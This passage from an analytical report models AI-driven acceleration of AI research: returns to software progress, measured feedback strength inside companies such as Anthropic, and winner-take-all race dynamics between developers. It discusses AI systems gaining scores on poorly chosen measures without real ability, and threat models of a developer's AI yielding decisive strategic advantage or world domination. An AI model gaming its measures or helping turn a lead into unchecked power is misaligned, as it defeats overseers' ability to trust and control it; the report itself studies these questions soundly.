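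The correction should subtract only the part of the gain that came from later growth in compute. The most extreme version counts only the 2.6-fold gain, which is the 0.09 a year in Tadepalli's average and on its own would put r at about 0.1. That subtracts too much, because discovering the transformer took research and the discovery was valuable at once. By the same extrapolation, the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017, which is more than half of the 2023 gain on a logarithmic scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of today's chips could benefit immediately from a similar discovery.

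The experiments also leave the size of the effect uncertain. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate over several powers of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about a fifth of all gains to the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent to it. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't explain. Scale-dependent gains probably bias r upwards, but by much less than a factor of ten.

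### Training models and running them

The threshold at r = 1 concerns how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, but most of the evidence measures the compute needed for training. Training efficiency and runtime efficiency may improve at different rates. If a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to build a model more useful than two copies of the old one, estimates based on training efficiency underestimate r.

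Direct measurements of the cost of running AI also have problems. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but this includes cheaper hardware and pricing changes. Tadepalli relies on *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which removes the effect of hardware and finds a 3.2-fold improvement a year on the science questions. The 90 per cent interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and the estimate covers only models with publicly available weights over about a year and a half.

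Some of that improvement also came from spending more on training. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual so that it costs less to run. According to Tadepalli, 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce the running cost about tenfold. A company with a fixed stock of chips could do much less of this, so counting it as software progress makes r too high. Still, the rates for training and running AI come from different data, so it is somewhat reassuring that they are so close, at 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold a year.

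### From past returns to future ones

Even a perfect estimate from past progress would describe human researchers working with a growing supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden want to estimate the returns to fully automated research with a fixed supply of chips, so they start with an estimate from past progress in computer vision and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
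| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Two of these adjustments have some empirical basis, and the rest are mostly judgement. The first adjustment assumes that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The correction for hardware scale compares two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition, one of 9 months and another, which holds the level of capability fixed, of 16 months.

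The upward adjustments nearly triple r, and the downward ones then cut it by more than two-thirds. The final value is close to 1 only because these large, uncertain corrections roughly cancel. Without the first adjustment, the remaining steps would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this uncertainty better than the median does.

The equation may also fail when research input grows much faster than it ever has. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that a sudden millionfold increase in AI labour would produce enormous progress almost at once. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so applying past returns to such an increase would overstate the early speed-up.

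Future returns could also be higher than past ones. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Someone who had estimated r from earlier years could not have predicted that jump.

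## Measuring the feedback inside AI companies

Historical estimates of r describe research that people did. AI now does part of that work, and in 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much it helps. These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback loop is today.

### Following one improvement round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

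- r is the returns to software research.
- u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one ECI point.
- v is the number of ECI points gained when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

Suppose AI gains one extra point. Research effort rises by u, which eventually raises software efficiency by r × u, which in turn adds r × u × v points. Progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point eventually leads to more than one further point:

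r × u × v > 1

This is the earlier condition for partial automation, r > 1/a, with a replaced by uv, because a 1% increase in software efficiency raises research effort by uv%.

From here on, loop strength means the product r × u × v.

### A calibration below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They put v at about 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. This assumes that a better algorithm raises capability as much as the training compute it saves would. At that value of v, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

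With these values, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold.

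Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of capability on research is the most uncertain link.

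The choice of r matters just as much. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research input still triples, r is about 2.1. The required gain then falls to about 7 per cent per point, so a 9 per cent gain would be enough. The finding that the loop is below the threshold therefore depends on either fairly slow efficiency growth or some scepticism about what the staff reported.

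The value of v is also less certain than it looks, because many past algorithms worked best at large scale. In an extreme example from the paper, better algorithms stop raising capability beyond a point set by the available training compute. However, companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were adding compute so quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

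### What companies and their staff report

Most of the evidence on u consists of productivity figures. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the staff's own estimates. METR's 2026 survey collected estimates from a wider group of technical workers, and OpenAI reported how it divides its research compute.

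| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark | Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic | About 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own output | About 4 times (median) |
| METR's survey | Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity | 1.4 to 2 times |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs its internal coding models | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

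None of these directly measures u, the extra research effort from one more point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the productivity gains hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error and wouldn't apply to Anthropic's engineers in 2026. Still, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR later had trouble repeating the 2025 trial because many developers no longer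 wanted to work without AI.

Anthropic has also tracked which coding problems its models can solve. *When AI builds itself*, as summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, reports that Claude's success rate rose from under 20 per cent in September 2025 to 76 per cent in May 2026 on open-ended problems, and from 65 to 90 per cent on routine ones. These figures support the view that u has been rising, because AI has become useful for a much larger part of the work.

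OpenAI's figure gives another way to estimate u. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI shows how much one per cent more AI labour adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one extra ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Multiplying that percentage by the budget share gives u. With r = 1, the loop would therefore reach the threshold only if AI labour accounted for at least half of research spending.

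The current share is probably much lower, but nobody outside the companies knows it. OpenAI's share of research compute for coding rose 100-fold, so it can't have been above 1 per cent before the rise, and the company hasn't published its present level. If AI labour took 10 per cent of research spending, u would be 1.5 to 3 per cent and the loop strength 0.1 to 0.2. These estimates could be too low if companies haven't yet adjusted their spending to what AI can do, which seems likely when the share is changing so fast. The evidence on what an extra point is worth is also old and combines two studies.

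### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Code is only one part of research. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, interpret results and discuss them with colleagues. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a simple model to estimate how much Anthropic's extra code adds to a researcher's total output. Suppose that researchers spent half of their time on code before AI helped them, and that AI doesn't speed up anything else. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of

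8^0.5 = 2.8

The result barely depends on that elasticity. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers move their time to whichever is slowing them down. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would spend only 17 per cent of their time on code, so AI must have made them 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83 per cent of their time on code and be only 4.8 times as fast. In both cases, total output rises by a factor of between 2.75 and 2.91.

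The quality of the code matters more. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and if AI also helps less with the most important code, total output would roughly double. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long AI runs and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check. A reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

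Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have raised a researcher's output about 2.5-fold, but some colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions. The effect could also be larger. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

When researchers become more productive, they still have to share the company's computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The limit on compute may explain why Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own output, while the company said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic also said AI had sped up engineering more than research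 judgement.

The next table puts these numbers into the calibration in place of the fourfold gain, again spread over 16 ECI points.

| Rise in research effort | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year (r = 1) | Loop strength if it rises tenfold (r = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (staff estimate) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.8-fold (Kwa's model, labour only) | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 1.8-fold (Kwa's model, fixed compute) | 0.23 | 0.49 |

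The bottom row fits the definition of u best because research effort in the model includes compute as well as labour. On this evidence, the feedback loop in mid-2026 had about a quarter to a half of the strength it needed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Newer data suggest that AI progress at Anthropic has already sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more access than earlier studies had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

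METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, is a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the factor to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

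METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on tasks without them.

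The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. Including the newest internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. The estimate was higher than some informed people had expected, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

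Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

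The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the definition, the company must expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

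### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

Doubling the pace of progress is different from making acceleration self-sustaining. Suppose that growth in staff, chips and training runs would raise capability by G points a year without any help from AI, and that the loop has a constant strength S below 1. Each extra point then leads to S further points, which lead to S² more, and so on. The pace eventually settles at

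G × (1 + S + S² + …) = G/(1 − S)

A feedback loop with half the required strength doubles the pace of progress, and one with 90 per cent of it makes progress ten times as fast. As in the earlier case of growing computing power, the eventual pace rises smoothly with the strength of the feedback and lasts only while outside inputs keep growing.

METR's estimate implies a rough value for the loop strength, S. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an S of 0.42. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, S falls to 0.24. These values are similar to those from Kwa's model, although the two methods use quite different data.

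This calculation can't show that the loop is below the threshold, because it assumes the pace has settled. If progress is still speeding up, the calculation underestimates S. It can also overestimate S, because a company that moves much of its existing compute to coding agents gets a boost it can't repeat indefinitely. OpenAI could raise the share of research compute for coding 100-fold only because it started from a tiny share.

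### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate, based on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2. If r is 1 and v is 6.5, all the AI progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6.

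Naam supports the estimate with a broader argument about diminishing returns. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but real research is harder than benchmarks, and large gains on particular measures lead to much smaller gains in overall progress. Research also needs exponentially more resources just to keep up its pace. Companies may therefore need better AI just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, in which case progress wouldn't accelerate even with a large productivity gain.

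This last point is a good reason not to treat productivity figures as evidence of a runaway. But Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and METR's report has weakened that claim. A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without feedback. METR's central estimate of the speed-up is well above that, even after subtracting the part METR attributes to other causes.

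Naam's range could still be right if the speed-up at Anthropic is temporary, or if it mostly reflects better scores on well-specified tasks. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would fit his range. The estimate from budget shares also gives 0.1 to 0.2 if companies spend a tenth of their research budgets on AI labour. Noah Smith, who published Naam's post, remained undecided because the case rests on so many assumptions. Naam also called for better data and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

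Even if Naam was right about September, the loop may not stay that weak. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If u keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks, the time needed to reach the threshold depends on how far u is from it and how fast u rises.

### Patel's case for acceleration

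Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen very quickly. AI has advanced fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and Patel argues that AI research also has many checkable measures of success. Companies can therefore train AI to be good at AI research before it is good at most other jobs. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

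GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel's forecast requires about six years of progress in one. If software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows about 4.5-fold, software would have to improve at roughly 13 times its usual rate to make up for the missing years of compute growth. By Greenblatt's formula, this takes about 100 times as much research labour with the same research compute. A company that had fully automated its research could plausibly supply that much, so the forecast doesn't require the loop to pass the threshold, as long as compute doesn't become a tight bottleneck. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, even 1,000 times the labour made research only ten times as fast.

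Some readers objected that AI is much less useful in ordinary jobs than this forecast suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply recorded with Max Farrens, Patel (2026) agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics but can't replace a video editor. Patel argues that narrow skill at AI research would be enough, because the discoveries it produced would make later systems more capable in general.

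Cindy Wu raises a harder objection, that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures AI can't exploit. A system can raise its score on a badly chosen measure without gaining the ability its designers wanted. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods developed for one purpose often prove useful for many others. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it later worked for general text and images.

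These examples show that narrow research can produce general gains, but it may not always do so. Cunningham and colleagues model the case where it doesn't by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow feedback loop could pass its threshold while broad capabilities improved slowly, for instance because they needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace. AI might then make rapid advances in software and mathematics without speeding up less self-contained work nearly as much.

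Data is the most likely obstacle of this kind. Patel argues that better pretraining data came mainly from filtering and from generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This reply is reasonable for pretraining but weaker for the later stages of training, where companies pay outside specialists for examples and feedback. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering is a one-time boost, but think AI could help produce more of the data for later stages.

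Even a research task whose results are very easy to check can be hard to automate. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human improvements cost roughly $2,500 in labour per 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on AI labour soon stops helping.

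METR published that result in July 2026, before GPT-6 and the newest Claude models came out, so the plateau may have moved since. Research judgement has also been improving. When Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Patel's forecast becomes much more plausible if newer agents can keep finding improvements long after the easy ones are gone. If their results level off at only a slightly higher cost, cheap AI labour will do little to strengthen the loop, even in the part of research that is easiest to check.

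## Winner-take-all races between developers

A company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away from its competitors. On the winner-take-all view, better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, so the lead grows until one developer dominates. Any balance between rivals would then be unstable. The opposite view is that rivals copy advances too quickly for anyone to keep a lead.

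### Sources of the argument

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer has what he calls a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. Whether any developer gains such an advantage depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader's takeoff ends before the rival's begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

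In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of this chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes could lead to such an advantage, especially if they surprised everyone. Short of that, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, since even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of world output. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a 250-fold rise would give it the same output.

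The economist W. Brian Arthur described a market version in 1989. Suppose that half of all customers prefer product A and half prefer product B, but each new user makes a product more useful to everyone else, and new customers choose the product they like less if it leads by more than 10 users. If customers arrive in random order, the lead wanders until one product is 11 users ahead, which takes about 120 customers on average. Everyone after that chooses the leading product, so chance determines which product wins. If extra users don't make a product more useful, the market stays split.

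*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams behave when only the first AI counts. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In one case, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows them all. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 83 per cent.

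This model assumes that the winner takes everything and that the gaps between teams are fixed in advance, so it is not evidence that leads grow. It does show that teams who expected a winner-take-all race would cut their precautions even if they were wrong. When capabilities are public in the model, the leader also cuts more the closer its nearest rival is, so a large lead makes the race safer.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected AI developers to trade and copy innovations as other industries do, so a project that relied only on its own ideas would fall behind those that shared. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that a lead could be decisive even if many projects advanced together. If technology progressed 10 times as fast as usual, a 3-year lead would be worth 30 years at the ordinary pace, and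 at 100 times the usual speed, a 0.3-year lead would be worth the same. The leader could protect its lead by hoarding its innovations. But Kokotajlo accepts that the argument fails if leaks also become ten times as fast.

### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose that two developers follow the same growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, and one is a time τ behind. The laggard passes through every level that the leader did, always τ later, so the gap in time never changes. The ratio of their capabilities is

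A(t)/A(t − τ)

The leader's advantage, in doublings, is the number of doublings it has made during the last τ. If its doublings are taking less and less time, more of them fit into τ and the ratio grows.

If p is below 1, the ratio equals (t/(t − τ))^(1/(1−p)), where t is the time since the leader's growth curve left zero. The ratio falls towards 1 as t increases. If p is exactly 1, the ratio stays at e^(kτ). If p is above 1, the ratio is (1 + τ/T)^(1/(p−1)), where T is the time left until the leader's growth would become infinite. The ratio grows without limit as T shrinks to zero.

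The next table gives the ratio for a six-month lead when the leader's first doubling takes 12 months.

| Leader's improvement since the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 32-fold | 1.08 | 1.41 | 3.3 |
| 1,024-fold | 1.01 | 1.41 | 32 |

With p = 1.5, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 32 in about six months. With p = 0.5, the ratio shrinks but the absolute gap grows, from about half the leader's starting level to 13 times that level. Whether the lead is growing therefore depends partly on whether absolute or proportional differences matter.

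Limits on the leader's growth also limit the ratio. If a minimum generation time held each doubling to at least one month, a six-month lead could never produce a ratio above 64, or six doublings. If software has a ceiling, the laggard reaches it six months after the leader and the ratio returns to 1. A runaway would then give the leader a large technical advantage only for months, unless the leader used that time to gain something a rival couldn't win back.

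### Unequal computing power

So far the developers have differed only in when they started. Suppose instead that the leader always has more computing power. When r is below 1, the research equation implies that the ratio of their software efficiency eventually settles at

(leader's compute / laggard's compute)^(r/(1−r))

A developer with twice its rival's computing power ends up with software that is twice as efficient if r is 0.5, 16 times as efficient if r is 0.8, and 512 times as efficient if r is 0.9. One developer could therefore become dominant even if r stayed below the threshold of 1, and the size of its lead would rise smoothly with r instead of jumping at the threshold. However, reaching these ratios might take a long time, and the formula assumes that the laggard learns nothing from the leader.

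### Copying the leader

Laggards do learn from leaders. They read papers, hire staff and train models on the output of better ones. Let m be the share of the remaining gap that copying closes per unit of time. The laggard's equation becomes

dA₂/dt = kA₂^p + m(A₁ − A₂)

where A₁ is the leader's level and A₂ the laggard's. If p is 1, any copying at all eventually brings the ratio down to 1. If p is above 1, copying closes the gap only while

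m > (p − 1)g

where g is the leader's growth rate. In other words, copying alone has to halve the gap within the leader's doubling time divided by p − 1. With p = 1.5 and a leader that doubles once a year, halving the gap every two years is enough. If the leader speeds up to eight doublings a year, copying has to halve the gap every three months.

A fixed rate of copying therefore holds the ratio down at first but not later. If m stayed at 1 per year, copying would be more than enough to hold the ratio down at the start. At eight doublings a year, however, the two forces would balance only at a ratio of about 3.6, and that ratio would keep rising as the leader sped up. Copying keeps the developers together only if it speeds up along with research. Kokotajlo makes the same point in his concession about faster leaks.

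The leader has some control over m. Rivals can train on a model's output only if they have access to the model, so a company that uses its best systems only internally gives them less to copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from American models. The paper singles out distillation because it could be both important and fairly easy to prevent. If much of China's progress is derivative, it would slow down when American progress did, so the present gap is weak evidence of how quickly China could catch up with a leader that paused.

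### Acceleration without a single winner

Developers can also copy each other. Burtsev extends the reproduction number R to several developers whose discoveries help one another, and proves that a group can be above the threshold even when every member is below it.

Suppose that each unit of progress at one of two similar laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both gain equally, each round of feedback multiplies their gains by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Any difference between their gains shrinks to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of its previous size in each round. Progress accelerates while the laboratories' gains become more equal, so a runaway in AI research doesn't have to produce a single winner.

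Burtsev uses simulations to compare three ways of organising research. A baseline effort of 1 matches the scenario in which R rises slightly above the threshold before falling again.

| Organisation | Baseline effort | Years until the first AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing global blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

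The open ecosystem transitions to superintelligence fastest and with the least effort. In the closed case, the laboratories gradually diverge. Burtsev chose the inputs, including different feedback delays for each case, to illustrate the mechanisms, so the results don't show which arrangement would be fastest in practice.

### Four prizes

"Winning" the AI race may mean a technical lead, a larger market share, more of the world's computing power, or military and political dominance. A winner-take-all argument needs a separate premise for each.

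| Prize | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Lasting technical lead | Growth keeps accelerating and rivals can't copy fast enough, or the leader keeps a large advantage in compute |
| Market share | Customers benefit from using the same system as others, or find it costly to switch |
| Share of compute | The leader can turn its lead into money for chips faster than its rivals can raise money elsewhere |
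| Military or political dominance | The leader can turn its AI into power before rivals catch up or governments intervene |

A developer can win one of these without the others, and competitors may want different ones. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, describes American laboratories as betting on frontier models that need enormous computing power, and China as concentrating on open models and rapid use across its economy.

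### Gaps between the leading companies

The leading American companies' best public models are close in capability. In data up to May 2026, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.4 on its capabilities index, compared with 156.6 for Google's best model, 156.2 for Anthropic's and 155.1 for Meta's. The top score had been rising by about 1.1 points a month since GPT-5, so Google and Anthropic were about three months behind. That lead is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

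These scores show no sign of one company pulling away. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all available by June 2025, scored within 3.9 points of each other. By May 2026, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three companies had narrowed slightly to 3.2 points. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that by November the frontier was still largely a contest between these three.

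Public scores leave out systems that companies keep for themselves, and those systems matter most for a lead that grows through internal research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That would be evidence for the winner-take-all view if competitors had not sped up as well, but nobody has published a comparable study of them.

### Chinese and open-weight models

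Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree about its size and direction. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The news site The Decoder reports that CAISI also found the gap widening.

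Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so comparisons of open and closed models mostly measure the same gap. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI found that the lag had grown slightly.

| Measured by | Models that trail | Period | Lag |
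|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight | Start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from methods. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model had to score higher, the lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. Epoch AI also warns that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because developers tune them more heavily for public benchmarks.

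Percentage gaps look much smaller and have been shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, compares the scores of top models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that China's shortfall fell from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

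These percentages can't be converted into months, and they make models with close scores look more alike than they are. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another 94 per cent, the second model's score is only about 3 per cent lower, but it makes twice as many mistakes. Scores on an old benchmark would also converge as both models approached 100 per cent, even if the leader were pulling away on harder tasks.

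How Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the tests used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it far behind the strongest American models at hacking. Those models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

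The most recent forecast is for a wider gap. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would still be within the range Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025.

Measuring how the capability gap changes when the leader speeds up would test the winner-take-all argument. A constant lag in months would not count against the argument, because the derivation above keeps the lag constant even in a runaway. Seven months of progress at 1.1 points a month is about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If the pace doubled and the laggard stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to about 15 points, which would support the argument. If the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall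 to three and a half months, which would suggest that the laggard was keeping up by copying. Most measurements so far come from before METR's estimate of a doubled pace, so they are a weak test of what happens next. Private tests without a low maximum score would be the most informative.

### Customers, money and chips

Market evidence from 2026 mostly goes against lock-in, at least among software developers. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June, and Gul reports that it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter by the end of the month. In the 30 days to 7 October, the most used model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released only in September. China Daily puts its use at about 85 trillion tokens, compared with 55 trillion for the third-placed model, from the Chinese company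 Z.ai.

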